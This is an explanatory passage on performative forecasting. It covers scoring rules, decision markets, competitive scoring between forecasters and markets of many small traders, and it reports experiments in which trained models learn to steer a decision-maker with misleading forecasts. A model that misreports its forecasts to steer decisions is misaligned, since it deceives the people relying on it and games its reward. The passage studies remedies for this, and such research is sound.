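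*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests having forecasters predict observable proxies for each action's consequences, so that their scores no longer depend on which action the decision-maker takes. The decision-maker can then always take the action that looks best instead of choosing randomly, though the forecasts are only as useful as the proxies.

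#### Paying for good results

The doctor could instead pay the forecaster 1 for each recovery and nothing otherwise. The forecaster would then want the doctor to pick the better treatment, but any pair of forecasts that ranked it first would earn the forecaster the same amount. Forecasts of 90% and 80% would earn as much as the honest 50% and 20%.

Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions, so that a forecaster never gains by steering the choice to earn it. Here that difference is 0.3. If the bonus is 0.25 times one minus the squared error, an honest forecaster expects about 0.69 in total, compared with 0.41 for one who misleads the doctor into choosing the second treatment.

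The decision-maker has to know the smallest difference between actions and express the value of every result as a number. Hudson objects that people often can't specify what they want so precisely. If they instead report afterwards how satisfied they are, the forecaster may gain from an action that changes what they want or their ability to report it.

#### Training on conditional forecasts

Estimating the misstatement from several cases, as described above, also works for conditional forecasts. It removes the reward for steering towards a predictable action but doesn't penalise a false forecast for an action that nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues' result on training therefore assumes that every action has some chance of occurring, whatever the forecast. If the forecast also affects outcomes only through the actions and the model is flexible enough, a single refit to enough data gives the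 correct forecasts. These forecasts are both stable and optimal when scored by their misstatement, so the two targets no longer conflict.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson found a way for a decision-maker to get honest forecasts without acting at random or assigning a value to each outcome. Two or more forecasters predict the result of every action, and each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. For two forecasters with squared error, the difference between their expected losses is

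$$\big[(p_1-q)^2+q(1-q)\big]-\big[(p_2-q)^2+q(1-q)\big]=(p_1-q)^2-(p_2-q)^2,$$

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the chosen action and q is its true probability of success. The variance cancels. Choosing a more predictable action helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains an advantage from it.

The decision-maker also needs a suitable way to combine the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, only the most favourable forecast for each action counts. Suppose Ann and Ben both know that the two treatments have success chances of 50% and 20%. Their log scores would be as follows:

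| Reports | Treatment chosen | Ann's score | Ben's score | Ann's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | First | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Ann reports 10% for the first, Ben is honest | First | −1.20 | −0.69 | −0.51 |
| Ann reports 60% for the second, Ben is honest | Second | −0.84 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Both report 10% for the first | Second | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Ben reports 10% for the first, Ann is honest | First | −0.69 | −1.20 | +0.51 |

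Ann can't hide the better treatment by herself, because Ben's forecast of 50% still counts. If they both hide it, either of them can earn 0.51 by telling the truth.

Hudson's main theorem generalises this. If there are at least two forecasters and they all know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the action they would have chosen with full knowledge, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports where no forecaster could do better by changing only their own. Hudson also proved that among symmetric rules, only this kind of competition gives such a guarantee whatever the decision-maker's preferences, so developers would have to build this competition in deliberately.

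Forecasts for the actions not taken can still be wrong, though a rival could profit by exposing a large enough error. The decision-maker can make those forecasts honest too by choosing at random among the actions they consider acceptable. They can leave out catastrophic actions altogether, which the method of Chen and colleagues does not allow.

The actions must also be described in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts may still influence what they order there. Listing every meal at every restaurant could produce thousands of options, but the diner can repeatedly halve the list by asking which half would lead to the better result, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

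#### When forecasters know different things

The theorem makes the strong assumption that everyone knows the same probabilities. Suppose instead that Ben knows nothing about either treatment and always reports 50%. The doctor averages the two forecasts, a method that Hudson proved also works for two equally informed forecasters if the doctor maximises expected benefit. If Ann is honest, the averages are 50% for the first treatment and 35% for the second, so the doctor chooses the first and Ann's reward is zero. If she reports 10% for the first treatment, its average falls to 30%, so the doctor chooses the second and Ann's expected reward is 0.19. She gains by steering the doctor towards the treatment she understands better than Ben does.

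Hudson considers this less of a concern when both forecasts come from the same model, since copies of a model share its knowledge. However, they can also share its mistakes, which competition between them does not correct.

The cancellation also applies only to influence that affects both forecasters' scores equally. If the ticket site could email discount codes after both forecasts were in, it could forecast a sell-out and then cause one, outscoring a rival whose forecast was lower.

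#### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those whose forecasts looked best. Hudson included the effect of each forecast on the decision in the training gradient, to make the incentive to steer as strong as possible.

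One model was trained for accuracy alone, and two others were trained with competitive scoring. One of these competed against an identical copy of itself, and the other against a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network. The model trained for accuracy alone became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's benefit levelled off early. With either kind of competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's benefit kept rising.

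Hudson thinks that steering reinforces itself. A model that forecasts an action's results badly gains by discouraging that action, and it then has less incentive to improve the forecast, because a more accurate one could lead the decision-maker to choose the action.

A second experiment began with a model that had already learned to steer. Competition with an identical copy reduced steering about as well as removing the decision from the gradient, which is a form of stop-gradient. Competition between slightly different versions reduced it faster and by more. This advantage was statistically significant over the stop-gradient method but not over the identical copy. The results changed little when Hudson used squared error, more forecasters or a different way of combining the forecasts.

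These experiments show that competition can work even when training strongly rewards steering. They are a weaker test of the shared-knowledge assumption, because the competing forecasts came from the same model and differed only slightly.

#### Public forecasts

The same subtraction can remove the variance from the score of a public forecast. Suppose the ticket site announces p, and a second forecaster sees the announcement and makes a private forecast. The second forecaster can't influence the concert, so their best forecast is the true chance, f(p). Subtracting their expected squared error from the site's leaves the squared misstatement, (p − f(p))². The site then does best at a fixed point. This method requires only one event, unlike the method that compares similar concerts, but it also requires a second forecaster who knows how fans respond. It doesn't make the site prefer one fixed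 point to another.

### Markets with many small traders

Traders in a prediction market share their influence, like the five ticket sites described earlier. In a simple model from Oesterheld and colleagues, each trader submits one forecast, and the market's forecast is their average, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. The event then happens with probability f(m), where m is the market's forecast. For squared error, a trader with share w makes a forecast p that satisfies

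$$p-f(m)=w\,f'(m)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

This is the equation for a single forecaster with the influence multiplied by w. A trader with 1% of the capital receives the full penalty for a wrong forecast but has only 1% of a single forecaster's influence on the event. If a hundred equal traders forecast the concert, each announces about 70.07%, compared with the single site's 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that as every trader's share shrinks, the individual forecasts, the market's forecast and the true probability all converge to a fixed point.

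One large trader can spoil this. Suppose someone owns half the capital and very small traders own the rest. The large trader announces 73.4%, the small traders announce 70.5%, and the market's forecast is 72.0%. The true chance is 70.5%, so only the small traders are right. Treutlein and Hudson point out that fans might start following the small traders instead of the market, and then the model would no longer describe how forecasts affect the event.

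The model also assumes that every trader knows the response function and makes only one forecast. Treutlein and Hudson say it is unclear what happens if traders trade repeatedly, and note that private information makes such markets harder to analyse.

A small trader can't choose which fixed point the market reaches, but traders' shared expectations can determine it. If everyone expects the market to settle on a 90% chance of a bank run, no trader with a thousandth of the capital can profit by announcing 10%. A forecast of 10% would be just as stable if everyone expected that instead.

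The result applies to markets whose forecasts influence events directly. Othman and Sandholm proved a separate impossibility result for markets that a decision-maker uses to choose between actions. In those markets, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

### Comparing the remedies

Most of these methods reward honest forecasts without making good outcomes more likely. When any of several forecasts would come true if made, someone usually still has to choose among them.

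| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | When it is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential scoring rule | Almost all of the misstatement | Hugely uneven penalties and a preference for the highest or lowest fixed point | Yes-or-no events with a known limit on the response |
| Estimating the misstatement from similar cases | The reward for making outcomes predictable | Noisy scores and no preference among fixed points | Several similar cases receive the same forecast |
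| Scoring only unread forecasts | Any reward for the forecast's effects | Answers that may be wrong once people read them, and no attempt to reach a fixed point | Some answers can stay hidden and someone can check the outcomes |
| Conditional forecasts with random choices | The reward for influencing the decision | Some bad decisions and erratic scores, but no choice among fixed points | The stated actions account for all influence, and every action is tolerable |
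| Payment for results with a small accuracy bonus | The forecaster's reason to recommend a worse action | Possibly false forecasts for actions not taken | The decision-maker can put a value on every result |
| Scoring forecasters against each other | The advantage from making outcomes predictable | Steering by better-informed forecasters and, for public forecasts, no preference among fixed points | Forecasters share the same knowledge |
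| Many small traders | Almost all of each trader's influence | Shared expectations that may settle on a harmful fixed point | No trader or group controls much of the capital |
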